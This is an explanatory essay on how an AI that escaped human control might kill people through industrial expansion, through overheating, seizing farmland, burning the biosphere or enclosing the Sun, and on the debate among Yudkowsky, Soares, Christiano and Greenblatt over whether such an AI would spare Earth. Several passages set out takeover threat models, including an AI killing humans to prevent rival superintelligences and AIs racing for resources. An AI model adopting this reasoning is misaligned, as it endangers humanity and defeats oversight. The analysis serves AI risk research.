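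Another response is to block some sunlight. Goldblatt and Watson consider this as a defense against a runaway in the distant future, when the Sun will be brighter. They think reflective particles in the upper atmosphere wouldn't last long enough and that even sunshades in space might need too much maintenance. To offset waste heat, the shade would also have to double whenever industry does. It would have to block about 1% of absorbed sunlight after six doublings, 17% after ten, 68% after twelve, and all of it midway through the thirteenth. Even a perfect shade would therefore allow fewer than four doublings beyond the point where heat becomes lethal, and the last would leave hardly any light for crops.

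Industry could instead move to space. A data center in orbit can shed heat only by radiating it, so it needs large radiators. At about 27 °C, a flat panel that radiates from both sides gives off roughly 800 watts per square meter, so each gigawatt of heat needs a little over a square kilometer of panel. Moving all of today's energy use into space would take about 24,000 square kilometers of radiator, roughly the area of Vermont. An industry able to grow a thousandfold on Earth could probably build that.

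Zhu and Zhu (March 2026) discuss plans for data centers in orbit, including one that Elon Musk had recently proposed. They add that each data center must spare the Earth more heat than its launch releases. That may not be hard. If a rocket burns 500 megajoules of fuel per kilogram of payload, and the equipment uses 100 watts per kilogram, the equipment would offset the heat from its launch in about two months.

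### When heat would come first

Industry in space would save people only if industry on Earth stopped growing. An indifferent AI could gain from expanding in both places, so the ability to leave Earth isn't enough to make it stop expanding here. Industry in space also might not overtake industry on Earth in time. If it started at a thousandth of the size, and industry on Earth doubled every year, it would have to double about every six months to catch up within nine years.

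The AI would also need an energy source large enough to cause the problem. By Nachtrieb and Smith's estimates, the world's coal, oil, gas and uranium hold about 644,000 exajoules. If energy use grew 2.3% a year, that would run out in about 140 years, before the sixth doubling. If energy use doubled every year, it would last about nine and a half years, roughly until the heat became lethal. Growth beyond that would require a source like nuclear fusion. Fusion could use deuterium, a form of hydrogen, and seawater holds enough of it to match all the sunlight the Earth absorbs for about 4 million years.

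An AI that cared only about output would have little reason to stop expanding industry when the Earth became hot enough to kill people, because its machines would lose little efficiency at those temperatures. The highest possible efficiency of a heat engine is 1 − (cold temperature ÷ hot temperature), in kelvins. For a power plant running at 800 K, 12 °C of warming lowers that limit from 64% to 62.5%. The same warming raises the theoretical minimum energy for erasing a bit of information by about 4%, and real computers already use far more than the minimum.

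Human control is therefore the most plausible way to stop growth on Earth before heat kills people. Binder thinks a ban on automated industry would be hard to maintain, because any country that allowed it would soon be far richer than its rivals. A limit on total heat would leave much more room for growth than a ban. Countries could agree to stop after the sixth doubling, when energy use on Earth would be 64 times today's, and set no limit on industry in space. An AI that had escaped human control could accept the same limit, and whether it would depends partly on how much it would lose from the delay.

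## What could expansion do to the air, living things, matter and sunlight?

Apart from overheating the planet, industrial expansion could kill people most directly by taking the land that grows their food. An optimizer could also burn living things for fuel, take planets apart for raw material or surround the Sun with collectors, but these steps would gain it very little or come much later. The oxygen in the air would last about a million years even if nothing replaced it.

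### Oxygen

Electric motors and computer chips run equally well without oxygen, which rusts steel and feeds fires. Servers that Microsoft ran in a sealed, nitrogen-filled underwater data center failed one-eighth as often as servers on land. The company's engineers suspect this is because nitrogen is less corrosive than oxygen and because nobody was there to bump the equipment. An AI that wanted its computers in nitrogen could seal them in, as Microsoft did, without changing the atmosphere.

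An indifferent AI might destroy the plants and algae that produce oxygen, but this would lower the oxygen in the air only slightly. Keeling, Powell and colleagues (2021), in *Impacts of Changes in Atmospheric O2 on Human Physiology*, calculate that if all photosynthesis stopped and all the organic matter in vegetation, soil and permafrost then decayed, oxygen would drop by 1.2%, from 20.9% of the air to 20.7%. Burning all the world's fossil fuels would remove another 1.6%, by their highest estimate. Together, the two losses would affect breathing about as much as climbing 230 meters.

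The loss of oxygen is small because decay uses up nearly all the oxygen that plants make. The oxygen in the air built up over millions of years, from the tiny share of plant matter that sediment buried before it could rot. Keeling and colleagues reject an earlier forecast of much larger losses. That forecast extended a curve fitted to recent measurements and ignored the limited supply of fuel.

Without plants, people would starve long before they suffocated. Once the dead plants had decayed, only exposed rock and volcanic gases would keep consuming oxygen. Catling and Zahnle (2003), in *Evolution of Atmospheric Oxygen*, put the oxygen stock at 3.8 × 10¹⁹ moles and the yearly loss at about 1.8 × 10¹³ moles, so it would last 2.1 million years. Oxygen would fall to the lethal level of roughly 10% in about half that time. *Ice core evidence for atmospheric oxygen decline since the Mid-Pleistocene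 transition* gives a lifetime of more than a million years, and *Super-Earths, M Dwarfs, and Photosynthetic Organisms* gives a few million.

Industry could use up oxygen faster by burning carbon. By Catling and Zahnle's figures, sedimentary rocks hold enough carbon to consume about 15 times the oxygen in the air, though most of it is too thinly spread to be worth burning. Halving the oxygen this way would release about 7 × 10²⁴ joules, nearly 12,000 years of energy use at today's rate. If energy use doubled every year and all of it came from burning carbon, the heat would become lethal after about nine years, when oxygen still made up more than 20% of the air.

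Carbon dioxide would become dangerous before oxygen ran short, because burning carbon replaces each molecule of oxygen with one of carbon dioxide. If all the carbon dioxide stayed in the air, it would reach 4%, an immediately dangerous level, while oxygen was still at about 17%.

Other poisons could act at far lower concentrations. If a gas kills at ten parts per million, the amount needed is only about a ten-thousandth, by volume, of the oxygen that would have to be removed to halve the supply. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* names poisons as a threat but doesn't estimate how much such gas an automated industry would release. Poisoning is a more plausible danger than suffocation, though nobody can say how likely it is without knowing what the factories would make.

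### Living things as fuel

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares argues that an indifferent AI would burn the biosphere because it contains a lot of energy. He recalls that burning a square meter of it yields about ten times as much energy as collecting a day's sunlight from the same area, but warns that he hasn't checked the calculation for years.

Figures from the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas support him, at least on land. *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (Freitas, 2000) estimates that an average square meter of land carries about 10 kilograms of living matter, with about 10⁷ recoverable joules per kilogram, or about 10⁸ joules in total. Visible sunlight delivers at most about 10⁷ joules to the same square meter in an eight-hour day.

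The total energy in the planet's living things is less certain. Multiplying 10⁸ joules per square metre by the Earth's land area gives 1.5 × 10²² joules. Elsewhere in the paper, Freitas puts the total at about 10²³ joules, but that figure applies the energy content of dry wood to the wet weight of living things. Freitas estimates that living things contain 1.1 × 10¹⁵ kilograms of carbon. If they yield as much energy per kilogram of carbon as dry wood does, the total is about 4 × 10²² joules.

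All the living things on Earth contain as much energy as the planet absorbs from sunlight in one and a half to four days. The Sun gives off that much energy in about a ten-thousandth of a second or less. The bodies of eight billion people weighing 60 kilograms each contain about 5 × 10¹⁸ joules, which the Earth absorbs in 40 seconds.

Soares replies to this kind of comparison that an AI can take both the Sun and the biosphere, as long as harvesting living things yields more energy than it uses. Wood clearly does, since power stations already burn it. But the gain shrinks as industry grows. After nine doublings of energy use, the whole biosphere would power industry for only two to seven weeks. Christiano, in his reply to Soares, calls the resulting gain in speed a rounding error compared with what an AI would gain by not having to keep the Earth livable.

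### Machines that eat the biosphere

Freitas was studying a faster threat to living things. In *Engines of Creation*, the engineer Eric Drexler had warned that microscopic machines that copy themselves might spread like pollen and reduce the biosphere to dust within days. People call this the *gray goo* problem, and Freitas calls the process *ecophagy*, or eating the environment. Nobody has built such a machine, and Freitas thinks one would be very hard to design and highly unlikely to arise by accident.

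Living things would be a good raw material for these machines because they supply both carbon and energy. Carbonate rocks hold thousands of times as much carbon but very little usable energy. If a machine of about 70 million atoms copied itself every 100 seconds and never ran short of material, its copies could convert the biosphere in a little over two hours. Spreading across the Earth on the wind would take longer, about a month from one release site or six hours from 10,000.

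Heat sets a stricter limit. Freitas assumes that building a kilogram of these machines gives off about 100 million joules, so rapid growth would warm the planet until they could no longer work. The shortest time for the last doubling is

t = E / (4πR²εσT⁴ − S).

E is the heat that the last doubling releases, and S is the heat arriving from the Sun. The first term in the brackets is the heat that an Earth of radius R radiates at temperature T, where ε measures how well its surface radiates and σ is a physical constant. The difference between the two terms is the Earth's spare capacity to shed heat. Keeping the warming to about 4 °C would extend the whole process to about 20 months, while allowing an average temperature of 27 °C would shorten it to about seven months.

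The process might also run short of energy. Turning all the carbon in living things into machines would take about 1.2 × 10²³ joules at Freitas's rate. That is about three times the chemical energy those living things contain, if the estimate based on dry wood is right. Freitas accepts that chemical energy alone might not be enough. The machines would then also have to collect sunlight, which would slow them down.

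None of this limits how fast the machines could kill. McCluskey (2000), in *New paper on Grey Goo problem*, points out that they could cut living things into pieces and leave most of the digestion for later. A machine that converted 10% of the local biomass and stored the rest could spread about ten times as fast as Freitas's limit allows. The speed of killing depends on the energy needed to disable an organism, and neither McCluskey nor Freitas calculates the minimum.

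Freitas concludes that people could detect every scenario he examined early enough to respond, partly because the machines would give off heat. McCluskey doubts that detection is the hard part, since people often notice wildfires and invasions early and still can't stop them. Freitas's defense also depends on having equally advanced machines ready in advance, which people might not have if an AI had developed the technology first.

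### Farmland and fresh water

Existing kinds of machines could displace farming. Solar panels, mines, factories and data centers all need land, and much farmland is flat, sunny and close to roads. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes a scenario in which robots come to do most of the world's work and buy most of its goods. In one region after another, farming earns less than covering the fields with solar panels and other equipment for machines. Humans have too little money or political power to object, and most of them starve within a few years of the end of farming, even though nobody set out to kill them.

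Critch and Tsimerman offer this as a possibility and don't calculate when it might happen, but a rough estimate is easy to make. Freitas considers machines that cover all the world's land and turn 30% of visible sunlight into useful energy for eight hours a day. They would supply about 6 × 10¹⁵ watts (40 watts per square meter), 300 times what people use today. Today's solar farms, which leave gaps between panels, average nearer 10 watts per square meter.

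Farms and pasture cover about a third of the world's land, and ice covers about a tenth. An industry that ran on solar power and used farmland last would fill the remaining land after about five doublings if its panels produced 10 watts per square meter, or about seven if they produced 40. It would use up the farmland before it doubled again. Farmland would therefore run out before the heat became lethal, which would take about nine doublings. Nuclear power or panels floating at sea would delay the loss of farmland.

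The optimizer would gain a lot of energy by covering the world's farmland with solar panels, which could supply 24 to 96 times today's annual energy use every year. Burning everything alive on Earth would supply only 24 to 66 years of today's use in total.

Industry could also take fresh water, mainly for cooling. Evaporating a kilogram of water carries away about 2.4 million joules, so removing all the heat from today's energy use by evaporation would take roughly 260 cubic kilometers of water a year. After six doublings of energy use, it would take about 17,000, which is about two-fifths of the flow of all the world's rivers. Factories could use seawater or air for cooling instead, but an indifferent AI would choose rivers wherever using them took fewer resources.

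Without farmland, people could grow crops under lamps, but if 1% of the electricity ended up as food, a minimal diet for everyone would take about three and a half times as much power as humanity now uses for everything. People with no share in the automated economy couldn't afford that much power, and the world's grain stocks would feed them for only a few months.

### Taking planets apart

The best-known calculation of how an industry might dismantle a planet comes from Armstrong and Sandberg's *Eternity in six hours* (2013). They argue that a civilization like ours could send probes to every galaxy within reach, which makes it more puzzling that nobody has visited us. By their estimate, the launches would use about six hours of the Sun's output. To collect that energy, they propose dismantling Mercury to build a *Dyson swarm*, a vast number of separate solar collectors orbiting the Sun.

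The plan starts with one square kilometer of solar panels on Mercury. The panels power machines that mine the planet and throw material into space, where other machines turn it into more collectors. These beam energy back to speed up the mining. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that:

- the collectors deliver a third of the energy that reaches them;
- a tenth of the delivered energy goes into lifting material off the planet;
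- half the material is suitable for collectors;
- turning it into working collectors takes five years.

On these assumptions, Mercury would be gone after 31 years, with most of its mass removed in the last four. Half of Mercury's mass would be enough to enclose the Sun, at Mercury's distance, in a layer equivalent to half a millimeter of iron.

The last four years look much too fast. Pulling Mercury apart against its own gravity takes 1.8 × 10³⁰ joules. If a tenth of the energy delivered goes into this, and most of the work happens in four years, the machines would handle about 1.4 × 10²³ watts. Even if only a tenth of that became heat at the surface, Mercury would have to reach more than 7,000 K to radiate it away, hotter than the surface of the Sun. Armstrong and Sandberg mention the difficulty of cooling the planet's core, but not this surface heating. A slower schedule or enormous radiators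 might solve it.

The Earth would be a harder target. For a planet of mass M and radius R with the same density throughout, the energy needed to separate all its matter is

3GM² / 5R,

where G is the gravitational constant. For the Earth this comes to 2.2 × 10³² joules, or about a week of the Sun's total output. (The true figure is about a tenth higher because the Earth's core is denser than its crust.) The sunlight that reaches the Earth would take about 40 million years to supply as much, so an optimizer would need a swarm around the Sun first.

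The job could take much longer than a week, even with a week's worth of the Sun's output available. If an additional tenth of that energy were released as heat on the ground, and machines could work at 1,000 K, the Earth would need more than 20,000 years to radiate the heat away. Everyone on the surface would die near the start of the job.

An optimizer would also have material available that takes less energy to extract. Each kilogram of the Earth takes about seven times as much energy to remove as a kilogram of Mercury, and asteroids take almost none. The Earth makes up only about 0.2% of the mass of the planets, though it has 18 times Mercury's mass. An AI trying to get all the matter it could would reach the Earth eventually, but an AI could build a swarm like Armstrong and Sandberg's without touching the Earth.

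### Enclosing the Sun

A swarm of solar collectors could kill people by blocking their sunlight. Soares argues that an AI that didn't burn the biosphere would freeze it by enclosing the Sun. In Armstrong and Sandberg's design, the collectors orbit at Mercury's distance, between the Sun and the Earth, so a complete swarm would leave the Earth dark.

Freitas's figures for the heat stored in air and water allow a rough estimate of how fast Earth would cool without sunlight. The planet now radiates about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts, and cooling the whole atmosphere by 1 °C removes about 5 × 10²¹ joules. If the air also received no heat from the land and sea below, it would at first cool by about 2 °C a day. Places far from the sea could drop below freezing within a week or two.

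The oceans store about a thousand times as much heat as the air and would keep coasts and islands milder for months. If the water stayed well mixed, the whole ocean would take about eight years to cool to its freezing point, though ice would cover much of the surface sooner. Deep water would stay liquid under the ice for more than a century. People outside shelters would starve long before then, because crops would stop growing as soon as they lost sunlight.

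The Earth might not lose all its heat, however. If the swarm's collectors were one-third efficient, they would turn the other two-thirds of the sunlight into heat and radiate it as infrared light. If that light spread evenly in all directions, the Earth would absorb about 227 watts per square meter on average, compared with 238 from sunlight today. Water vapor and carbon dioxide would stop much of it high in the atmosphere, so the ground could still freeze. Plants can't grow on infrared light, so the food supply would fail even if the planet stayed warm.

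Soares's conclusion that people would die is therefore better supported than his claim that the Earth would freeze, which depends on where the swarm sends its waste heat. Both claims assume that the AI doesn't leave a gap in the swarm for the Earth or supply it with artificial light. The Earth receives only about half a billionth of the Sun's light.

Freitas describes a way to darken the Earth with much less material. Airborne machines less than a thousandth of a millimeter across could build copies of themselves from gases in the air, using sunlight for power. In his model, about 370 million tonnes of them, less than the weight of all living people, would cover the sky. A single machine could multiply to that amount in two days, ignoring the time needed to spread. People would have about three and a half hours between the first 1% of dimming and the full effect.

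At what Freitas calls complete opacity, the machines' combined shadows would equal the Earth's surface area. Because some shadows would overlap, about 37% of direct sunlight would still get through. An optimizer with solar panels on the ground would cut off its own power this way, so this route makes more sense as an attack or an accident than as a step in industrial growth.

### Which routes come first?

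If industry on Earth kept growing, people would lose their farmland or overheat long before a swarm darkened the sky. The table gives approximate times, measured in doublings of today's energy use.

| Route | When it could become lethal | What the optimizer gains | What supports it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking farmland | 5 to 8 doublings, if industry runs on solar power | 24 to 96 times today's energy use | A story by Critch and Tsimerman; rough arithmetic on land |
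| Burning living things | Any time machines can harvest them | 1.5 to 4 days of the Earth's sunlight, once | Energy and heat calculations by Freitas |
| Using up oxygen | About 13 doublings by burning carbon; about a million years by neglect | Less corrosion, which sealed buildings also provide | Measured stocks and flows in Keeling and colleagues and Catling and Zahnle; the motive is only asserted |
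| Darkening the Earth | About 40 doublings | Half a billionth of the Sun's light | A swarm design by Armstrong and Sandberg; *But why would the AI kill us?* asserts the freezing |
| Dismantling the Earth | After a swarm exists | 0.2% of the mass of the planets | Armstrong and Sandberg on Mercury; only an energy total for the Earth |

Christiano similarly considers climate damage from rapid industrialization much more important than a Dyson swarm, and much easier to believe. But if industry moved into space early and stopped growing on Earth, a swarm might be the first thing to threaten people. On Armstrong and Sandberg's optimistic schedule, it could do so about 30 years after the first panels reached Mercury.

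The two routes with the most detailed engineering calculations, self-replicating machines and the swarm, depend on technology that nobody has built. Covering farmland with solar panels would require only more of what industry already makes, but Critch and Tsimerman present this route as a story rather than an estimate. An estimate would need to include how much energy came from other sources, how much food people could grow on the land left to them, and who would own that land.

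## Would an AI spare the Earth because sparing it is cheap?

The fact that sparing the Earth would take only a tiny share of an AI's resources helps people only if the AI wants them to survive. Even a very slight preference for human survival might lead it to give up a billionth of its resources, but without one it has no reason to give up even a trillionth. Writers on both sides of the dispute accept this, but they disagree about how likely an AI is to have such a preference, whether it would be a preference for people as they are, and whether it would affect what the AI does in a race or a war.

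### The billionaire and the $77

Some people expect AIs to leave the Earth alone because the solar system is so large. Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024), replies with a comparison based on the Earth's share of sunlight. If the Earth has radius R and orbits at distance d, that share is the area of its disk divided by the area of a sphere around the Sun:

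πR² / 4πd² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰.

The Earth receives about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light. An AI that had surrounded the Sun with collectors would lose that share of its energy by letting the Earth keep its light. The same share of the French billionaire Bernard Arnault's $170 billion is $77. Arnault wouldn't notice the loss of $77, but a stranger who asked him for it would almost certainly get nothing.

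Yudkowsky thinks the size of Arnault's fortune explains very little. Arnault could buy a $77 cookie if he wanted one, but so could many people with far less money. Even if he spent $77 at a time on things chosen at random, his money would run out after about 2.2 billion purchases. There are far more possible purchases than that, so he probably wouldn't make any particular one.

Several readers criticized the comparison on the forum LessWrong, where the essay appeared as *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth* (an ASI is an artificial superintelligence). One pointed out that Arnault has given about $100 million to charity, which is about 0.06% of $170 billion and over a million times the share that the Earth would need. Another proposed a story in which Arnault seizes a company that earned its founder $77 a year and makes billions from it. The founder asks to keep the $77 so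 as not to starve, and most people would expect Arnault to agree.

The readers also argued about how many others would have an equal claim to such generosity. Arnault couldn't afford to give $77 to everyone alive, but an AI would have only one Earth to spare. However, the AI might see no reason to favor humans over other species or over the earlier AI systems that led to it.

Yudkowsky says he meant only that a powerful agent won't give up even a small part of its wealth for a goal it doesn't have. Arnault's donations are consistent with this, since he chose the causes. The argument holds for an indifferent AI, but it gives no reason to think that an AI would be indifferent.

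Soares argues that an indifferent AI would harvest both the Sun and the biosphere. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, he also gives a reason for an AI to kill people even if they had nothing it could use. People who have built one superintelligence could build another, which might be a serious rival. Soares thinks taking people apart would be easier than monitoring them all or building infrastructure that could survive whatever they made next.

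Shulman replied that running several superintelligent guards for every person would take little energy compared with what people need to live. Christiano similarly estimated that even a moderately advanced civilization could reduce the chance of serious trouble from humans to less than one in a billion by using much less than a trillionth of its resources. But an indifferent AI would compare the resources needed to guard people with those needed to kill them, and it would kill them if that took fewer.

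### Could people pay for their sunlight?

People might hope to earn their sunlight by working for the AI. The economist David Ricardo's law of comparative advantage seems to support this hope, because it shows that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. Yudkowsky illustrates the law with two countries that each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns.

| | Hours to make 10 hot dogs | Hours to make 15 buns | Total hours without trade | Total hours with trade |
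|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freedonia | 6 | 4 | 26 | 25 |
| Sylvania | 10 | 10 | 50 | 45 |

Freedonia makes extra buns and trades 30 of them for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs. Both countries then get what they want with less work.

The example compares trading with being left alone. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* points out that the law of comparative advantage applies only if each side can refuse to trade and keep what it has. Suppose a plot of land feeds a worker who makes goods worth $1,000 a year to an AI, and the AI could use the same land to make goods worth $5,000. The AI does better by trading with the worker than by ignoring the worker, but it does better still by taking the land.

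People could also starve without anyone taking their land by force. According to *On comparative advantage and AGI*, the law of comparative advantage describes how to divide tasks to produce the most, but the pay for a task can be less than a person needs to survive. The cost of supervising people could lower their pay further. One reader of *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* compared hiring humans to letting a toddler make dinner from $77 worth of ingredients.

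Trade would protect people if they could defend what they own, or if their work was worth more to the AI than the resources that keep them alive. Neither condition would be likely to hold once an AI had taken over the world.

### How much would sparing people cost?

Even a perfect collector would have to give up about half a billionth of the Sun's light to leave the Earth its sunlight. A simple gap in a swarm of collectors at Mercury's distance would let through much more, roughly one part in 70,000, because the Sun is a disk and not a point. Collectors farther out could catch most of the light that missed the Earth. Keeping people alive without the rest of the Earth could take far less power than lighting the whole planet. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so Yudkowsky puts the power needs of everyone alive at 800 gigawatts, about two parts in a quadrillion of the Sun's output, though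 growing their food would take more.

Christiano and Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, think an AI that took care not to kill people would lose more from delay than from forgone sunlight. It would spread more slowly at first, and the expansion of the universe would meanwhile carry some distant galaxies permanently out of its reach. Christiano guesses that keeping the Earth livable would delay an AI by closer to a month than a year. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Greenblatt writes that keeping people physically alive would probably delay it by less than a month and very likely by less than a year.

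It's possible to check what such a delay would cost. The region that a spacecraft could reach at nearly the speed of light now extends about 16.5 billion light-years in every direction, and its edge moves inward by about one light-year per year, measured in today's distances. Since volume grows with the cube of the radius, the share lost each year is about

3 / 16.5 billion ≈ 1 part in 5.5 billion.

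An AI delayed by a month loses about 1 part in 66 billion of its resources, and it would have to be delayed by five and a half years to lose a billionth. This is consistent with Christiano's estimate that an AI would gain between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources by killing people.

Greenblatt estimates the resources needed for several ways of sparing people. Preserving the Earth would probably take less than a billionth of all the resources an AI could eventually reach. Letting the oceans boil while people lived in shelters would take even less. *Uploading* people, which means scanning their brains and running them as software, might take about a trillionth. An AI that cared only slightly about people might therefore save them without saving the planet, or save only uploads that many of them wouldn't regard as themselves.

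### Zero weight and a minute one

A simple objective shows why such small preferences could decide whether people live. Let r be the share of reachable resources that the AI obtains, and let s be 1 if humans survive and 0 if they don't. The AI maximizes

U = r + w × s,

where w is the weight it puts on human survival. If sparing people costs a share c of its resources, the AI scores 1 − c + w by sparing them and 1 by letting them die. It spares them whenever w is greater than c.

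Suppose c is a billionth, or 10⁻⁹.

- **If w is 0,** sparing people lowers the AI's score by 10⁻⁹, so they die.
- **If w is 2 × 10⁻⁹,** sparing them raises its score by 10⁻⁹, so they live.
- **If w is −2 × 10⁻⁹,** the AI would kill them even if that cost it a billionth of its resources.

In the first case, people die even if sparing them would take only a trillionth of a trillionth of the AI's resources, as long as it would take some. In the second, they live even though the AI cares about resources 500 million times as much as it cares about them. Yudkowsky and Christiano can therefore both be right about what follows from their assumptions. The objective also shows why Christiano wants to discuss weak preferences in both directions, since a slight dislike of people could decide the outcome just as a slight fondness could.

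### Does caring slightly mean paying a slight share?

In the objective above, w is a share of everything the AI could ever have. An AI could care about people in a different way, by valuing them as much as some fixed amount of resources. With N as the number of galaxies it obtains, its objective might be

U = N + v × s,

where v is the number of galaxies it would give up for human survival. If the reachable universe holds 20 billion galaxies, a month's delay costs about 0.3 of a galaxy. Suppose v is 0.001, so that the AI values humanity as highly as 100 million stars. By ordinary standards that is an enormous concern for human welfare, but the AI would still let everyone die to avoid a month's delay.

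One reader of *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* gave a similar example, an AI that loses 1 point for every human it kills and gains 1,000 points for every star it uses. The reader thought this would be enough to make the AI slow its expansion and spare us. Killing eight billion people would lose the AI as many points as it would gain from eight million stars. But if a galaxy has 100 billion stars, a month's delay would lose it about 30 billion stars, so it would wait only about 12 minutes to spare us.

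The result changes if each additional galaxy matters less than the one before. Suppose the AI maximizes

U = log N + w × s.

If the AI loses a small share c of its galaxies, the first term now falls by about c, however many galaxies the AI has. The AI therefore spares people whenever w is greater than c, as in the first example.

The argument that an AI would spare the Earth because it would give up so little works only if the AI would still give up a billionth of its resources when that billionth could buy a great deal. Preferring a universe with humans in it, other things being equal, is not enough. The readers' discussion of *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth* includes a version of this objection in which an AI would pay a dollar for your survival. A dollar would not be enough once industry was taking the Earth apart, because the air and sunlight you now get for free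 would become expensive.

People often behave as if they had the kind of motives the argument depends on. Very rich people tend to give more to charity than people with modest incomes, and few would say that humanity should wipe out a harmless alien species to gain one more galaxy. Christiano points out that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year. He thinks most societies would pay far more than that to protect the environment, to help aliens, or even to treat fictional characters well or respect gods they doubt exist. This makes it reasonable to expect similar motives in an AI that learned from human behavior. It's weaker evidence about an AI that judges everything by the final arrangement of matter, since such an AI has no reason to favor the beings who were using the matter first.

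### Would it care in the right way?

Soares doubts that an AI would have even a tiny preference of the right kind. He writes that making an AI care "a tiny bit" is almost as hard as the entire alignment problem, if that care has to last after the AI becomes extremely capable and thinks through its values.

*Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that giving an AI some human values is not the same as giving it all of them at a low weight. With all of them at a low weight, the AI might leave people a small but pleasant share of the universe. If it had only some of them, or distorted versions, it might use that share for something people wouldn't want.

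Suppose an AI's objective gives weight w to survival, s, and s equals 1 whenever human minds exist in any form. Suppose also that preserving the Earth takes a billionth of all available resources, while uploading everyone takes a trillionth. The AI gets the same w either way, so it uploads everyone because that takes fewer resources. It would do the same even if w were as large as the value it places on all the resources in the universe. Greenblatt counts uploading people without their consent as death unless they would accept it on reflection, so on his definition an AI could put a huge weight on "survival" and still kill many people.

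Yudkowsky and Soares give other examples of what might happen if an AI cared slightly about "free people getting what they want." It might grant every wish within a small energy budget, until somebody wished for humanity's destruction. It might count all animals as people and build a paradise for nematodes, tiny worms that outnumber every other kind of animal. Or its other preferences might distort this one, just as people who love nature might still remove mosquitoes that kill children. They use these examples to argue that most ways of caring slightly about people would turn out badly, not to predict what an AI would do.

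Christiano thinks people are far too confident when they say an AI would almost certainly not care at all about the civilization that created it. He argues that preferences form in messy ways, and that there are many plausible ways for an AI to end up caring a little. He knows of no plausible account of AI psychology that would justify near-certainty that it wouldn't. He could see putting the chance that it cares as low as 50%, but not as low as 10%.

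Another reader of *But why would the AI kill us?* suggested a motive to which many of the supplement's examples don't apply. An AI might respect the boundaries of beings that already exist, much as a decent person doesn't enter a stranger's house to improve it. It wouldn't want to create humans if there were none, but it would leave existing humans alone, and it would treat intelligent octopuses the same way. The objection about distorted values is strongest against an AI that wants as much as possible of something human-like, since one that wants to avoid interfering has no reason to replace people with an improved version.

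Nobody knows how common it would be for an AI to want to spare the Earth. Companies reward their systems for behaving considerately, but an AI could learn to behave that way without valuing it, and even sincere concern could change as the AI became more capable.

#### Payment from elsewhere

An AI that didn't care about people might still spare them if others would reward it for doing so. It might expect to meet aliens who would want humans alive, or who would at least buy records of their brains. Christiano and Greenblatt also take seriously *acausal trade*, in which parties that can't communicate each act on a prediction of what the other would do in return. For example, a human civilization that kept control of its AIs might simulate AIs that falsely believed they had taken over, and reward the ones that treated people kindly. An AI that thought it might be in such a simulation would have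 a reason to be kind.

Greenblatt argues that such parties could pay an AI enough to spare humans even if only a tiny fraction of them cared about human survival. Soares accepts that an AI might sell stored brain states to aliens, but he says the arguments for cooperating without contact have always seemed like mumbo jumbo to him. He also thinks that people who ask why an AI wouldn't leave us alone rarely have alien buyers in mind. The payment would also have to be for keeping people alive on Earth, because otherwise the AI could kill everyone and keep their stored brain states.

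### What could defeat a small motive?

Greenblatt lists several reasons an AI that slightly wants to keep people alive could let them die anyway. One is impatience. An AI that cares equally about all future times loses very little by waiting a month, but an AI that valued resources 5% less for each year it had to wait would lose about 0.4% of their value, roughly four million times as much as a billionth. Greenblatt notes that impatience would also make a takeover less likely, since an impatient AI would gain less from distant galaxies and be more willing to accept a deal from humans.

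A race between AIs could have a similar effect. Suppose two AIs control equal industries that double every year, and one of them pauses for a month to move people into shelters. The other's industry becomes 6% larger, and if the two then expand at the same rate, the AI that paused ends up with 48.6% of the total instead of 50%. It has lost almost 3% of what it would have had, which is about 30 million times a billionth, and in a war it could lose everything.

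If both AIs paused, neither would fall behind the other. The danger therefore depends on whether they could agree to pause and trust each other to do so. Christiano thinks conflict between powerful AIs is the most likely reason humanity would die after a takeover. Soares expects less conflict, because he thinks a single AI could gain a decisive advantage quickly enough to keep any fight over resources short.

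An AI might also never get around to saving people. Greenblatt observes that people and organizations are very bad at pursuing small goals unrelated to their other work, even when those goals need few resources, because they still take planning and attention. A company might want a rare beetle on its building site to survive but make nobody responsible for moving it. He thinks it plausible but unlikely that a highly capable AI would neglect people in this way, since an AI managing a vast industrial expansion might handle small tasks better than a company does.

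A slight wish to keep people alive also wouldn't protect them if killing them made a takeover more likely to succeed. The gain from killing them could then be far more than a billionth, especially for a weaker AI that people had a real chance of stopping.

### How many people would die?

Greenblatt estimates that about half of all people would die, on average, if misaligned AIs took over. By "misaligned" he means AIs that seriously violate their developers' intentions and aren't controlled by another human group. He puts the chance of extinction within 300 years at about 25%. He calls his notes low-effort and the subject very speculative.

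His estimate for industrial expansion starts with an 85% chance that AIs would have at least a small motive to keep people alive. He gives a 20% chance that impatience, a race or neglect would defeat such a motive, so the chance that it exists and is enough is

0.85 × 0.80 = 68%,

which he rounds to 70%. He then allows a 30% chance that the AIs care much more, enough to spend over a thousandth of their resources on people. This lowers the chance that the motive fails from 20% to about 15% and raises the result to about 72%. The possibility that the AIs don't want to expand quickly raises it a little further. That leaves about a 25% chance that expansion kills a large fraction of people, which includes a 15% chance that it kills everyone. He doesn't derive the 15% from the other numbers.

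Other causes of death bring extinction to about 25%.

| Cause | Chance that many people die | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 25% | 15% |
| The AIs want people dead or drastically changed | 8% | 4% |
| The takeover itself | Not given; about 25% of people die on average | 5% |

The takeover figures assume that expansion doesn't cause extinction. In the 75% of cases where humanity survives, Greenblatt expects about 35% of people to die. That adds about 26% (0.75 × 35%) to the 25% from extinction, so expected deaths total about 51% of humanity. This averages very different outcomes, so it doesn't mean he expects half of humanity to survive.

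Much of the result depends on the chance that AIs would care even a little. One reader who found the structure of the argument reasonable put that chance at only 10–15%. Using that figure in Greenblatt's calculation, without his adjustments for stronger motives or slower expansion, gives a chance of about 90% that industrial expansion kills a large fraction of people. In the earlier discussion of Soares's post, Greenblatt himself put the chance of extinction given a takeover at about 33%, then revised his view to a 20% chance that more than 99% of people die.

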